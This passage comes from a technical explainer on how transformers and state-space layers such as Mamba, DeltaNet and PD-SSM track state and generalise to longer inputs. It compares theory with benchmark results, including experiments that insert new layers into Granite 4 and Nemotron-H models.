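The transformer needed far fewer examples to learn a single length than a mixture of lengths. With running totals after the input, it needed 20 examples to learn parity for strings of exactly 30 bits, but 1,000 for all lengths up to 30. This gap would be hard to explain if the transformer had learned one general rule.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* turns this comparison into a number called the sharing factor:

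sharing factor = (total examples needed by separate models, one for each length) / (examples needed by one model for all the lengths)

A factor well above 1 means examples of one length help the model learn other lengths. A factor near 1 means they don't help, so one model needs as much data as all the separate models together. A factor below 1 means training on a mixture of lengths is harmful.

For addition modulo 5, transformers had factors of about 1 or less in every format. The lowest was 0.28, with running totals after the input, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate transformers for each length. LSTMs and unrestricted state-space layers had factors well above 1, except when the totals came after the input, where they were around 1. In the other two formats, Mamba's factors were slightly higher than the transformers' but far lower than the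 LSTM's. The pattern was similar for reorderings of five objects and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia.

The paper then tested the models on inputs twice as long as the longest in training. Transformers scored close to chance in every format, even after training on the largest available datasets. With a running total at each number, LSTMs were perfect for moduli up to 20, and unrestricted state-space layers were perfect or nearly perfect at every modulus tested, up to 100. But when the totals came after the input, the recurrent models also scored around chance.

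The settings with high sharing factors were also the ones where models did well on longer inputs. This correlation covers only a few architectures and formats, and it doesn't show that sharing causes length generalisation, since a model that has learned the right update rule should do well on both measures. Some results were also erratic. When the LSTM was trained on only the final totals for parity, it was almost perfect at twice the training length for training lengths of 5, 10 and 20 bits, but close to chance for 30 bits.

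The conclusion that transformers learn a separate solution for each length is also an inference from how much data they need. The researchers didn't look for these solutions inside the models. The conclusion seems to conflict with pairwise merging, which uses the same procedure for every length up to 100. One possible explanation is that transformers fit lengths separately when data is scarce and find a general method only with far more data. Li and colleagues trained on 900,000 sequences with an answer at every step, whereas the sharing factor is based on the smallest training sets that work.

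### Why longer inputs cause errors

Pairwise merging may also explain why transformers share so little. A recurrent layer applies the same weights at every step, so each example trains the same rule that longer inputs require. A transformer has different weights in each layer, so if it learns to merge single updates in one layer, it must separately learn to merge pairs in the next, and then groups of four. A longer input can require a round of merging that no layer has learned.

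Adding layers doesn't solve this problem, because the new layers have nothing extra to merge when the training sequences are short. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding that larger fixed-depth transformers gained comparatively little on longer sequences.

The box results suggest a different cause. The remove tag can't explain most errors in longer stories of the original kind, because suppressing a removed object everywhere does no harm in those stories at any length.

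As the story gets longer, the model must combine more facts when it reaches the question. CodeLlama-13B already has trouble combining a box's original contents with one added object. A longer story also has more objects that move several times, so the model must work out which move came last.

The signals that the model relies on may also weaken later in the input. The model uses signals at the box numbers to place objects in boxes, and probes for an object's status became steadily less accurate at the box numbers of later sentences. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that this weakening contributes to errors in long stories, but doesn't show how many. The stories in that analysis had at most 12 operations, and the models weren't trained on shorter ones, so it doesn't directly test length generalisation.

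### Hybrid models

Adding a recurrent layer to a transformer doesn't guarantee that the model will use it to track state. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained models to add digits modulo 10 on sequences of up to 25 items. An LSTM alone was still 100% accurate at 100 items. Five hybrids, each combining an LSTM with attention in a different way, were all at least 99% accurate at 25 items, but their accuracy fell to between 11% and 73% at 30 items and to about 10%, or chance, by 50.

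The attention layers only had to pass the LSTM's answer along, but Phan and colleagues conclude that attention instead found a shortcut that worked at the training lengths, so the hybrid never had to rely on its recurrent part. To prevent this, they trained the recurrent part first and switched on attention later. On a task that combined addition with looking up an earlier item, hybrids trained this way were over 90% accurate at three times the training length.

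Which layer has long-range attention can also matter. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a three-layer recurrent model with attention to add up to 40 numbers modulo 5, and tested it on 80. When attention in every layer could reach back only five positions, average accuracy over three runs was 71%. Letting the lowest layer attend to 40 earlier positions reduced this to 19%, about the same as guessing. Making the same change in the top layer instead did not reduce average accuracy, which was 75% over seven runs, compared with 69% for the short-range model. The results also varied much less from run to run.

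These are small models trained on arithmetic, and neither experiment used Mamba-2 or the other state-space layers found in current hybrid language models. Phan and colleagues left out state-space layers because they expected such layers to have the same weakness as transformers, but some don't.

Research on the inner workings of larger hybrids has looked at retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled the attention layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two families of hybrid language models. Accuracy at finding a specific item in a long text fell to 0%, and the recurrent layers did not compensate. Retrieval was almost perfect when they kept only 15% of the attention heads.

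If a hybrid also solves the box task by retrieval, it may answer through its attention layers and make little use of its recurrent state. No one seems to have published probes of hybrid models on the box task that would settle this. Researchers could check whether the recurrent state contains the contents of all seven boxes before the model reads the question, and whether changing that state changes the answer. They could also test hybrids on the pill and peach stories, since a model that updates each box separately should answer those correctly.

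## Which state-space layers can track state, and which cannot?

The best-known state-space layers carry a state from token to token, but their ability to track state has nearly the same limit as that of transformers. Merrill and colleagues proved this for Mamba and for S4, an older layer that applies the same transition matrix to every token. With a fixed number of layers, both stay inside TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, they can't track every reordering of five objects. An earlier claim that linear state-space layers can imitate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

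The proof depends on how hard it is to multiply transition matrices. If bₜ is the input that the layer adds at step t, the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by every transition matrix that came after it:

xₜ = bₜ + Aₜbₜ₋₁ + AₜAₜ₋₁bₜ₋₂ + …

Threshold circuits can do the additions in constant depth, so only the products could take the layer beyond TC0. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also compute the products in S4, where each is a power of one matrix, and in Mamba, where every matrix is diagonal and a product of matrices splits into N separate products of numbers. Products of unrestricted matrices that change from token to token are harder, because they can encode the reorderings of five objects.

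Merrill and colleagues also trained a version of S4 whose full matrix depends on the token, and an ordinary non-linear recurrent network. One layer of either learned the A5 word problem at every length they tried, while S4 and Mamba, like transformers, needed more layers for longer sequences. They trained new models for each length, so this doesn't test length generalisation. Full matrices take too much computation for large models, so later designs use matrices between diagonal and full.

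### What a diagonal layer can store

A diagonal matrix scales each coordinate separately and moves nothing between coordinates. Suppose there are two cups and the ball is under cup 1, so the state is (1, 0). A diagonal matrix with entries a and b turns this into (a, 0), but a swap should give (0, 1). The layer's added term could produce (0, 1), but that term depends only on the current token, so it would be the same if the ball had started under cup 2.

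A change of coordinates doesn't help. Terzić and colleagues explain that it can almost always make a single fixed matrix diagonal, but can make several matrices diagonal at once only if the order of multiplying them never matters. The order does matter when one matrix swaps cups 1 and 2 and another swaps cups 2 and 3.

The added term does let a diagonal layer overwrite a value. Consider the switch problem from earlier, which no C-RASP program solves. One coordinate is enough:

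| Token | Multiplier | Added term | New state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (no change) | 1 | 0 | same as before |

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proves that, with finite precision, stacks of diagonal layers with non-negative multipliers, such as Mamba's, can solve every aperiodic finite-state problem at every length, but no other finite-state problems.

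The base version of the box task is aperiodic, so Mamba layers can represent a perfect solution for stories of any length. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's wording avoids the hardest kind of state tracking. If a Mamba-based model fails on longer versions of these stories, the likely cause is what it learned in training. The limit does apply to the version in which sentences move a box's whole contents.

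Parity is the simplest problem beyond a non-negative diagonal layer. When the input is a string of ones, each coordinate repeats the same step, x → ax + b. Starting from 0 with b = 1, three values of a behave very differently:

| a | States after 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | approaches 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows without limit |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates |

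With a non-negative multiplier, the state either settles or keeps growing, and at finite precision the layer eventually can't tell whether the number of ones is even or odd. A multiplier of −1 for ones fixes this, as described earlier, but only if zeros have a different multiplier. S4 allows complex multipliers but uses the same multipliers for every token, so it also fails on parity.

### Negative and complex multipliers

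Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of Mamba's multipliers from 0 to 1 to −1 to 1 by replacing each multiplier a with 2a − 1. They trained diagonal layers on parity with up to 40 bits and tested them on 40 to 256 bits. Layers with the original range did no better than random guessing, while those with the extended range scored perfectly. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also trained stably with the extended range and predicted text about as well as those with the original range.

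Flipping the sign of one coordinate alternates between only two values, so counting modulo 3 requires another operation, such as rotation. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a point around a circle. In real numbers, a rotation by an angle θ is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). For a third of a turn, the rows are approximately (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5). Applying this matrix repeatedly to (1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.87), then (−0.5, −0.87), then (1, 0) again, so the state counts modulo 3. Multiplying by −1 is a rotation by half a turn.

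Complex multipliers were common in state-space layers before Mamba, but designers dropped them because they didn't seem to help with language. *Mamba-3* (2026) brings them back for state tracking and makes them depend on the token.

Rotations still have a limit. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that one complex diagonal layer can track a group of updates at finite precision only if their order doesn't matter. A stack of k layers can track a group if and only if the group breaks down into k such order-independent parts, each built on the ones before. A5 doesn't break down this way, so no number of complex diagonal layers can track it. Unlike the TC0 argument, this proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

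Tracking how three objects have been reordered takes two layers. The six possible reorderings match the six ways to fit an equilateral triangular tile back into its outline by rotating it in thirds of a turn and turning it over. The first layer stores 1 if the tile is face up and −1 if face down. The second layer stores an angle. When a token rotates the tile clockwise, the second layer adds 120° if the tile is face up and subtracts 120° if face down, since a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise from the other side.

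| Update | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 1 | 0° |
| turn over | −1 | 0° |
| rotate clockwise | −1 | −120° |
| turn over | 1 | −120° |

The tile ends face up, a third of a turn anticlockwise from where it began. Turning it over twice and then rotating it would have left it a third of a turn clockwise. Neither layer's computation depends on order by itself, so the order matters only because the second layer reads the first layer's state.

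Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested whether they exceeded 90% accuracy on sequences of at least 100. One complex diagonal layer met this standard on all six order-independent tasks, reaching between 200 and 1,000 updates. Two such layers can in theory track permutations of three objects and the even permutations of four, but the trained two-layer models failed on both tasks. A one-layer non-linear recurrent network reached 1,000 updates on both.

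When training instead started close to the hand-built solution, a complex diagonal model did learn to reorder three objects, and it worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Training can therefore settle into the right solution from nearby, but it rarely does so from a random start. This problem seems different from the one transformers have with parity, where even tiny changes to the weights eventually ruin the solution.

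### Swaps by reflection

DeltaNet moves information between coordinates at moderate cost. Its transition matrix is

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the do-nothing matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number. The layer computes k and β from the token. Multiplying the state by kkᵀ picks out the part that lies along k, and the layer subtracts β times that part. With k = (1/√2, −1/√2), the result depends on β as follows.

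| β | Rows of A | (1, 0) becomes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | nothing |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | averages the two coordinates |
| 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | swaps the two coordinates |

Standard DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can go only halfway to a swap. At β = 1, the information about which cup the ball was under is lost. Grazzi and colleagues let β range from 0 to 2, which makes the full swap possible.

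Letting β reach 2 in DeltaNet is the same remedy as for Mamba, because both changes allow negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. DeltaNet's matrix has eigenvalue 1 − β along k and 1 in every direction at right angles to k, so β = 2 gives an eigenvalue of −1. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent layer needs a negative or complex eigenvalue to compute parity at every length, whether or not its matrix is diagonal.

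With the wider range, one DeltaNet layer can follow a shell game with any number of cups if each token swaps only two cups. This is enough to encode the S5 word problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a later proof that Gated DeltaNet, a variant that can also fade its whole state, can solve every finite-state problem if it has enough layers and the wider range.

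A single token may stand for a more complicated reordering, such as moving three cups in a cycle. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies several DeltaNet steps per token, each with its own k and β. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 3, from cup 3 to cup 2, and from cup 2 to cup 1. Reordering m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a layer with four steps per token can apply any reordering of five objects in a single token.

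The running time is proportional to the number of steps. The layer can skip a step by setting its β to zero. No step can increase the state's norm, so the state doesn't explode on long inputs. This would be hard to guarantee if the layer added up several corrections instead.

In experiments by Siems and colleagues, one layer with two steps per token learned to reorder three objects and kept working beyond the training length of 128. With one step per token, the model needed three layers. They prove that two layers would be enough, so training again failed to find a solution that the architecture can represent.

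### One 1 in each column

Many updates aren't reversible. For example, a lamp might be off, dim or bright. Pressing its button moves it from off to dim, dim to bright, and bright to off. Unplugging it and plugging it back in turns it off, whatever its setting was. Each setting gets its own coordinate, so off is (1, 0, 0), dim is (0, 1, 0) and bright is (0, 0, 1).

| Token | Off becomes | Dim becomes | Bright becomes | Rows of the matrix |
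| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| press | dim | bright | off | (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) |
| unplug | off | off | off | (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) |

Each column of a matrix shows what one setting becomes. In the matrix for "press", the first column has its 1 in the second row, because off becomes dim. Starting from off, the tokens press, press, unplug, press give (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the lamp ends up dim.

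A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each state and token, so each token's transition matrix has exactly one 1 per column. Terzić and colleagues based PD-SSM on this fact. Its transition matrix is P × D, where P has a single 1 in each column and D is diagonal with complex entries. One layer with N coordinates can simulate any automaton with N states. Terzić and colleagues also prove that some N-state automata need at least N − 1 coordinates if each state has one fixed code, so N is close to the minimum.

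The diagonal part D keeps the state stable because its entries all have magnitudes below 1. It can also save space. A counter modulo 60 would take 60 coordinates with P alone, but D can implement it with a single complex number that rotates by a sixtieth of a turn.

Multiplying these matrices also takes little computation, because the product of two of them again has at most one non-zero entry per column. The computer can store "press" as the list 2, 3, 1, which gives the new position for each old one. To combine two presses, it looks up each entry in the same list and gets 3, 1, 2. With 128 coordinates, this method takes 128 lookups and 128 multiplications, while ordinary multiplication of two full matrices takes about two million multiplications.

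A box story could have far too many states for the layer to use one coordinate for each. If 14 objects can each be in one of seven boxes or in none, the story has 8¹⁴ possible states, or about 4 trillion. But the layer can run several automata at once, in separate parts of its state called heads. Tracking each object separately takes 14 × 8 = 112 coordinates. This would work even when a sentence moves all the contents of a box. For "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", every object uses the same matrix, which sends Box 2 to Box 6 and leaves the other locations unchanged.

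### Choosing from a dictionary

PD-SSM produces a matrix P for each token by blending a learned dictionary of K full matrices, in proportions that depend on the token, and keeping only the largest entry in each column of the blend. Multiplying by the result takes little compute, but the blending takes a lot. With 1,024 coordinates and 2,048 tokens, the blends contain over 2 billion numbers. A Mamba-2 layer with the same number of parameters ran more than 40 times faster.

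*Flash PD-SSM* picks one dictionary matrix instead of blending them. At the start of each training step, it reduces every dictionary matrix to a list of N positions, one for the largest entry in each column. For each token, it then scores the dictionary matrices and uses the list from the one with the highest score. In the example above, it stores about 2 million numbers instead of 2 billion. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Flash PD-SSM trained no more than 6% slower than DeltaNet and used about 4–6% less memory.

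In theory, a layer that picks a matrix from a dictionary can simulate any automaton, as long as the dictionary has one matrix for each input symbol. Ordinary text has tens of thousands of different tokens, so many must share a matrix. This may not matter much, since most words don't change any state the model needs to track.

But these choices are hard to train, because training relies on measuring how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If the two best matrices for a token have scores of 2.1 and 2.0, raising the lower score to 2.05 changes nothing, while raising it to 2.11 switches the matrix. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and provides no direction for adjusting the scores.

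To compute its output, Flash PD-SSM picks one matrix and the largest entry in each column, but it calculates the gradient as if it had used a smooth blend in both cases. This method, called straight-through estimation, can give systematically wrong gradients. *Flash PD-SSM* acknowledges that existing theory doesn't adequately explain why the method works so well here, and suggests that it may be related to the layer's weaker results on language.

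### Training on 40 symbols and testing on up to 256

*Flash PD-SSM* compares these layers on four finite-state tasks: tracking a position on a circle of five places (cycle navigation), checking whether the first and last symbols are the same (even pairs), doing a calculation modulo 5 (modular arithmetic), and parity. The two-layer models were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols, with only the final answer as feedback, and tested on lengths from 40 to 256. The figures are average accuracies (%) over five runs.

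| Model | Transition matrix | Cycle navigation | Even pairs | Modular arithmetic | Parity | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | none | 24.4 | 90.4 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Mamba-2 | real diagonal | 48.4 | 100.0 | 33.1 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| DeltaNet | one step, β up to 1 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Mamba-3 | complex diagonal | 69.0 | 100.0 | 46.8 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
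| DeltaNet, wider range | one step, β up to 2 | 46.7 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 97.7 | 77.7 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | several steps | 46.3 | 100.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 80.7 |
| Flash PD-SSM | one 1 per column, picked | 92.7 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| PD-SSM | one 1 per column, blended | 99.5 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Chance | | 20.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

Including even pairs in the averages makes the weaker models look better than they are, because the task is so easy. A model only has to remember the first symbol and compare it with the last. Without this task, the transformer averages about 33%, barely above the chance level of 30%, and Mamba-2 averages about 45%.

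The parity column fits the theory well. Mamba-2 and standard DeltaNet, which have no negative eigenvalues, do little better than guessing, and extending DeltaNet's eigenvalue range to include negative values raises its score from 57.8% to 97.7%. Expressivity doesn't explain the differences in the cycle navigation column. Two DeltaNet layers with the wider range can count modulo any number, and so can one complex diagonal layer like Mamba-3's, but DeltaNet scored 46.7% and Mamba-3 scored 69.0%. PD-SSM's advantage on this task must come from how easily it learns the solution.

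Some of these comparisons are rough. Most baseline scores come from earlier papers, and the Mamba-3 score comes from a new run with two layers instead of the three used in the original experiments. Mamba-3's results also varied a lot between runs. In the earlier tests by Terzić and colleagues, an LSTM scored essentially 100% on all four tasks, so PD-SSM matches what non-linear recurrent networks could already do, but can be trained in parallel.

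All four tasks are at the soluble level or below. Terzić and colleagues also tested A5 and S5, again training on lengths of up to 40 and testing on lengths of up to 256. They varied how many different reorderings could appear as tokens. The scores are the best of three runs.

| Task | Different tokens | Gated DeltaProduct (one layer) | PD-SSM (one layer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A5 | 2 | 97.9% | 100% |
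| A5 | 12 | 60.5% | 100% |
| S5 | 4 | 88.7% | 100% |
| S5 | 8 | 57.4% | 100% |
| S5 | 32 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

A two-layer complex diagonal model scored only 15.5% on the easiest version of A5, as the theory predicts. The last row is more surprising, because a PD-SSM layer with the 128 coordinates used elsewhere should have room for a perfect solution to S5. S5 has 120 states, and the model's dictionary had 32 matrices, one for each token. But training got no further than guessing, which would be right about 0.8% of the time, so a layer that can copy any automaton won't necessarily learn a large one.

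### Parity from rounding errors

The rule that parity requires a negative or complex eigenvalue has an exception. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a DeltaNet layer that uses rounding errors to track parity with eigenvalues of 0 and 1. With k = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, the matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Suppose the computer rounds every product to two decimal places and the state starts at (0.12, 0.15).

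| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate | New state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0432 + 0.0720 → 0.04 + 0.07 | 0.0576 + 0.0960 → 0.06 + 0.10 | (0.11, 0.16) |
| 2 | 0.0396 + 0.0768 → 0.04 + 0.08 | 0.0528 + 0.1024 → 0.05 + 0.10 | (0.12, 0.15) |

In exact arithmetic, the state would move to (0.1152, 0.1536) at the first step and stay there forever. Rounding pushes it to one side of that point and then the other, so it alternates as a parity counter should. This result doesn't contradict Grazzi and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the computer doesn't round these multiplications.

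Linear layers more general than DeltaNet can produce a cycle without rounding. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue. If a layer alternates between them, starting from the state (1, 0), the state after each pair cycles through six values. Checking the eigenvalues of each token's matrix separately can therefore miss cycles that the matrices produce together.

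An unexpected experimental result prompted the paper's search for such constructions. Models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet with only non-negative eigenvalues generalised perfectly on the soluble tasks, in which a variable increases by some amount and wraps around. On general tasks, which include swaps, its performance dropped as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while the version with negative eigenvalues continued to perform well up to roughly ten times that length.

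It isn't clear that the trained models use rounding. The construction needs particular numbers and a particular rounding method, and the paper doesn't report finding anything similar inside a model. The result also seems to conflict with the parity scores above, where Gated DeltaNet with the standard range got 56.5%. The two experiments differ in model size, training data and the form of the answer, and any of these might explain the gap. Negative eigenvalues are clearly useful, but a layer without them may be able to do more than the older theory implied.

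### What a fixed-size state forgets

Better state tracking doesn't remove the main weakness of a recurrent layer, which is that its state has a fixed capacity. For example, a state of 128 numbers with 16 bits each can store 2,048 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so this state can hold at most about 136 random tokens exactly, whatever its transition matrix. Real models have much larger states, but their capacity still doesn't grow with the length of the text, whereas attention's memory does.

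*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* cites evidence from Jelassi and colleagues (2024) that transformers copy strings better than state-space models do, even though copying is well within TC0 and requires no difficult state tracking.

Short tests may not show the problem. *Flash PD-SSM* includes scores on MAD, a set of six small tasks meant to predict how well an architecture will handle language. Three of them involve recalling an item paired with another item earlier in the sequence. One is a plain version, one mixes in irrelevant tokens, and one is a "fuzzy" version in which an item can span several tokens.

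| Model | Plain recall | Noisy recall | Fuzzy recall | Selective copying | Memorising | Compression | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 94.1 | 86.8 | 29.8 | 99.6 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 74.5 |
| DeltaNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.7 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 42.2 | 71.8 |
| Flash PD-SSM | 97.4 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 47.8 | 70.4 |
| Mamba | 90.4 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 52.7 | 69.3 |

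The transformer has the best average, but DeltaNet beats it on all three recall tasks, probably because they are small enough for everything to fit in DeltaNet's state. The transformer's lead over DeltaNet comes from its scores on memorising facts during training and compressing a sequence into one vector.

DeltaNet does well at recall because its state is a matrix that stores pairs of keys and values. For each token, the layer checks what the state returns for the key k and corrects it towards the new value v. Siems and colleagues describe this as one step of gradient descent on the error in recalling v from k. When β = 1, the new value replaces the old one, so the operation serves as a memory cell. Flash PD-SSM instead moves values between coordinates according to a fixed dictionary, which suits simulating an automaton better than storing arbitrary pairs.

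A pure Flash PD-SSM model did worse than a DeltaNet or a transformer of the same size on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from the wider context. At 100 million parameters, Flash PD-SSM was right 10.8% of the time, DeltaNet 23.0% and the transformer 25.9%. At 230 million parameters, the scores were 19.7%, 30.8% and 34.2%. Flash PD-SSM did about as well as the other two on most of the other language tests in the comparison, so its difficulty seems to be mainly with recall.

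## What happens when state-space layers are inserted into a pretrained model?

Adding a few layers to a pretrained language model and training only those layers is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch to test a new kind of layer. *Flash PD-SSM* takes this approach with seven hybrid language models. It trains the added layers on box-task stories with up to 6 operations and tests the models on stories with up to 26. The experiment follows up a plan that IBM Research described after the original work on PD-SSM. Abbas Rahimi, who led that work, said the team was "fully focused" on bringing its benefits to IBM's Granite 4 models.

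### New layers in a frozen model

The seven base models are four Granite 4 models (300 million to 7 billion parameters) and three of Nvidia's Nemotron-H models (9 to 30 billion). All seven are already hybrids, made mostly of Mamba-2 layers. The researchers inserted new state-space layers at up to four places in each model, each directly before an attention layer. Each new layer takes the vectors from the layer below, updates its own state token by token, and passes its results to the attention layer.

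The original weights stay frozen, so training changes only the new layers, which make up less than 10% of the model. Training and testing took between 5 and 50 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Removing the new layers would restore the original model exactly. While they are in place, all text passes through layers trained only on box stories, so the model may get worse at other tasks, which box scores don't measure.

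The table gives accuracy (%) on stories with up to 6 operations, then on the longer ones.

| Base model | Mamba-2 inserted | DeltaNet inserted | Flash PD-SSM inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4, 300M | 83.77, then 53.29 | 82.42, then 49.64 | 82.85, then 53.42 |
| Granite 4, 1B | 96.51, then 72.81 | 95.72, then 68.59 | 95.92, then 74.95 |
| Granite 4, 3B | 98.41, then 85.32 | 97.53, then 84.12 | 98.53, then 90.68 |
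| Granite 4, 7B | 99.23, then 87.65 | 99.12, then 88.63 | 98.39, then 89.79 |
| Nemotron-H, 9B | 97.30, then 79.89 | 96.18, then 82.02 | 99.71, then 89.89 |
| Nemotron-H, 12B | 96.59, then 82.04 | 96.22, then 84.77 | 99.71, then 89.25 |
| Nemotron-H, 30B | 99.24, then 89.14 | 98.02, then 90.45 | 99.41, then 91.77 |

Flash PD-SSM scores highest on the longer stories in all seven models. Its lead over Mamba-2 ranges from 0.1 points in the smallest Granite to 10 points in the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. DeltaNet scores lower than Mamba-2 in the three smaller Granites and higher in the other four models.

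The two larger Granite models provide the clearest evidence about length generalisation. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Mamba-2 and Flash PD-SSM were almost equal on short stories but 5.4 points apart on longer ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Flash PD-SSM was slightly behind on short stories but 2.1 points ahead on longer ones. On the two smaller Nemotron-H models, Flash PD-SSM also did better on short stories, by 2.4 and 3.1 points, which may account for some of its lead on longer ones.

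The choice of base model matters more than the choice of layer. Going from 300 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy on the longer stories by 32 to 37 points, depending on the inserted layer. But size alone doesn't determine accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Granite with Flash PD-SSM did about as well as the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-H with DeltaNet. The comparison across sizes is rough, because the researchers used higher learning rates for the two smallest models.

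Flash PD-SSM's lead over Mamba-2 shrinks as Nemotron-H gets larger, from 10 points to 7.2 and then 2.6, so its lead in a much larger model may be well below 10 points.

### How much comes from training new layers at all?

Almost any training on box stories should improve a model's performance on them, so the experiment needs a comparison in which the model is trained without new layers. *Flash PD-SSM* uses LoRA for this, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to add to each one. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction takes 2 × 8 × 2,000 = 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

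On the 3-billion-parameter Granite, the results were as follows.

| Method | Up to 6 operations | Longer stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | not reported | 56.47 |
| DeltaNet | 97.53 | 84.12 |
| Mamba-2 | 98.41 | 85.32 |
| Mamba-3 | not reported | 85.33 |
| Flash PD-SSM | 98.53 | 90.68 |

Flash PD-SSM beats LoRA by 34.2 points, but inserting Mamba-2 layers already provides 28.9 of those points, or about 84%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding more of the layer type that already makes up most of the model. The same is true of the Granite models generally.

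On the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, by contrast, LoRA beat adding either Mamba-2 or DeltaNet layers. Adjusting a model's existing layers can therefore work better than adding new ones. This may be because Nemotron-H already has many recurrent layers that LoRA can adapt to the task.

LoRA's low score on Granite is hard to interpret without its score on short stories. If LoRA scored 98% there, the model learned the task but failed to extend it to longer stories. If it scored 60%, the model never learned the task properly, and we can't infer much about length generalisation from the comparison.

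Compared with LoRA, an inserted Mamba-2 layer makes the network deeper, usually brings many more trainable weights, and adds a running state. Inserting attention layers of the same size at the same four places would have helped isolate the effect of the running state. If the model with those layers had also scored about 85%, the extra depth and weights would explain the gain over LoRA. The paper has no such comparison, so the gap between LoRA and Mamba-2 is weak evidence that recurrence helps.

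The choice of base models is a bigger limitation. Granite 4 and Nemotron-H are already hybrids, so even the LoRA version has recurrent layers throughout. The experiment compares kinds of state-space layer inside models that already have many of them. It can't show how a pure transformer would do on the same stories, or how much it would gain from its first few state-space layers.

### Is the lead over Mamba-2 real?

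The paper doesn't report repeated runs for the box task, and results on longer sequences can vary a lot between runs. In the paper's cycle navigation test, for example, Mamba-3's average had a standard error of 11.7 points over five runs.

Consistency across the base models partly makes up for this. If Mamba-2 and Flash PD-SSM were equally good and each comparison came down to chance, Flash PD-SSM would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. But the training schedule could also explain the result. The researchers adjusted it to each base model to get the best evaluation results, and they don't specify whether they did so separately for each kind of inserted layer. A schedule that suits Flash PD-SSM could lower Mamba-2's scores.

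Further experiments on the 3-billion-parameter Granite varied the number of inserted layers. When inserting fewer than four, the researchers tried every possible combination of positions and averaged the results.

| New layers | Combinations of places | Mamba-2, longer stories | Flash PD-SSM, longer stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 82.83 | 80.84 |
| 2 | 6 | 85.55 | 86.74 |
| 3 | 4 | 85.68 | 86.05 |
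| 4 | 1 | 85.32 | 90.68 |

With one new layer, Mamba-2 was 2 points better. Flash PD-SSM led by 1.2 points with two layers and 0.4 with three. The 5.4-point lead appears only with four layers, the one setting where the result isn't an average over several placements. *Flash PD-SSM* interprets the table as showing that Mamba-2 stops improving after two layers while Flash PD-SSM can use all four. That may be right, but Flash PD-SSM gained nothing from its third layer and then 4.6 points from its fourth, so the four-layer result could also be due to chance.

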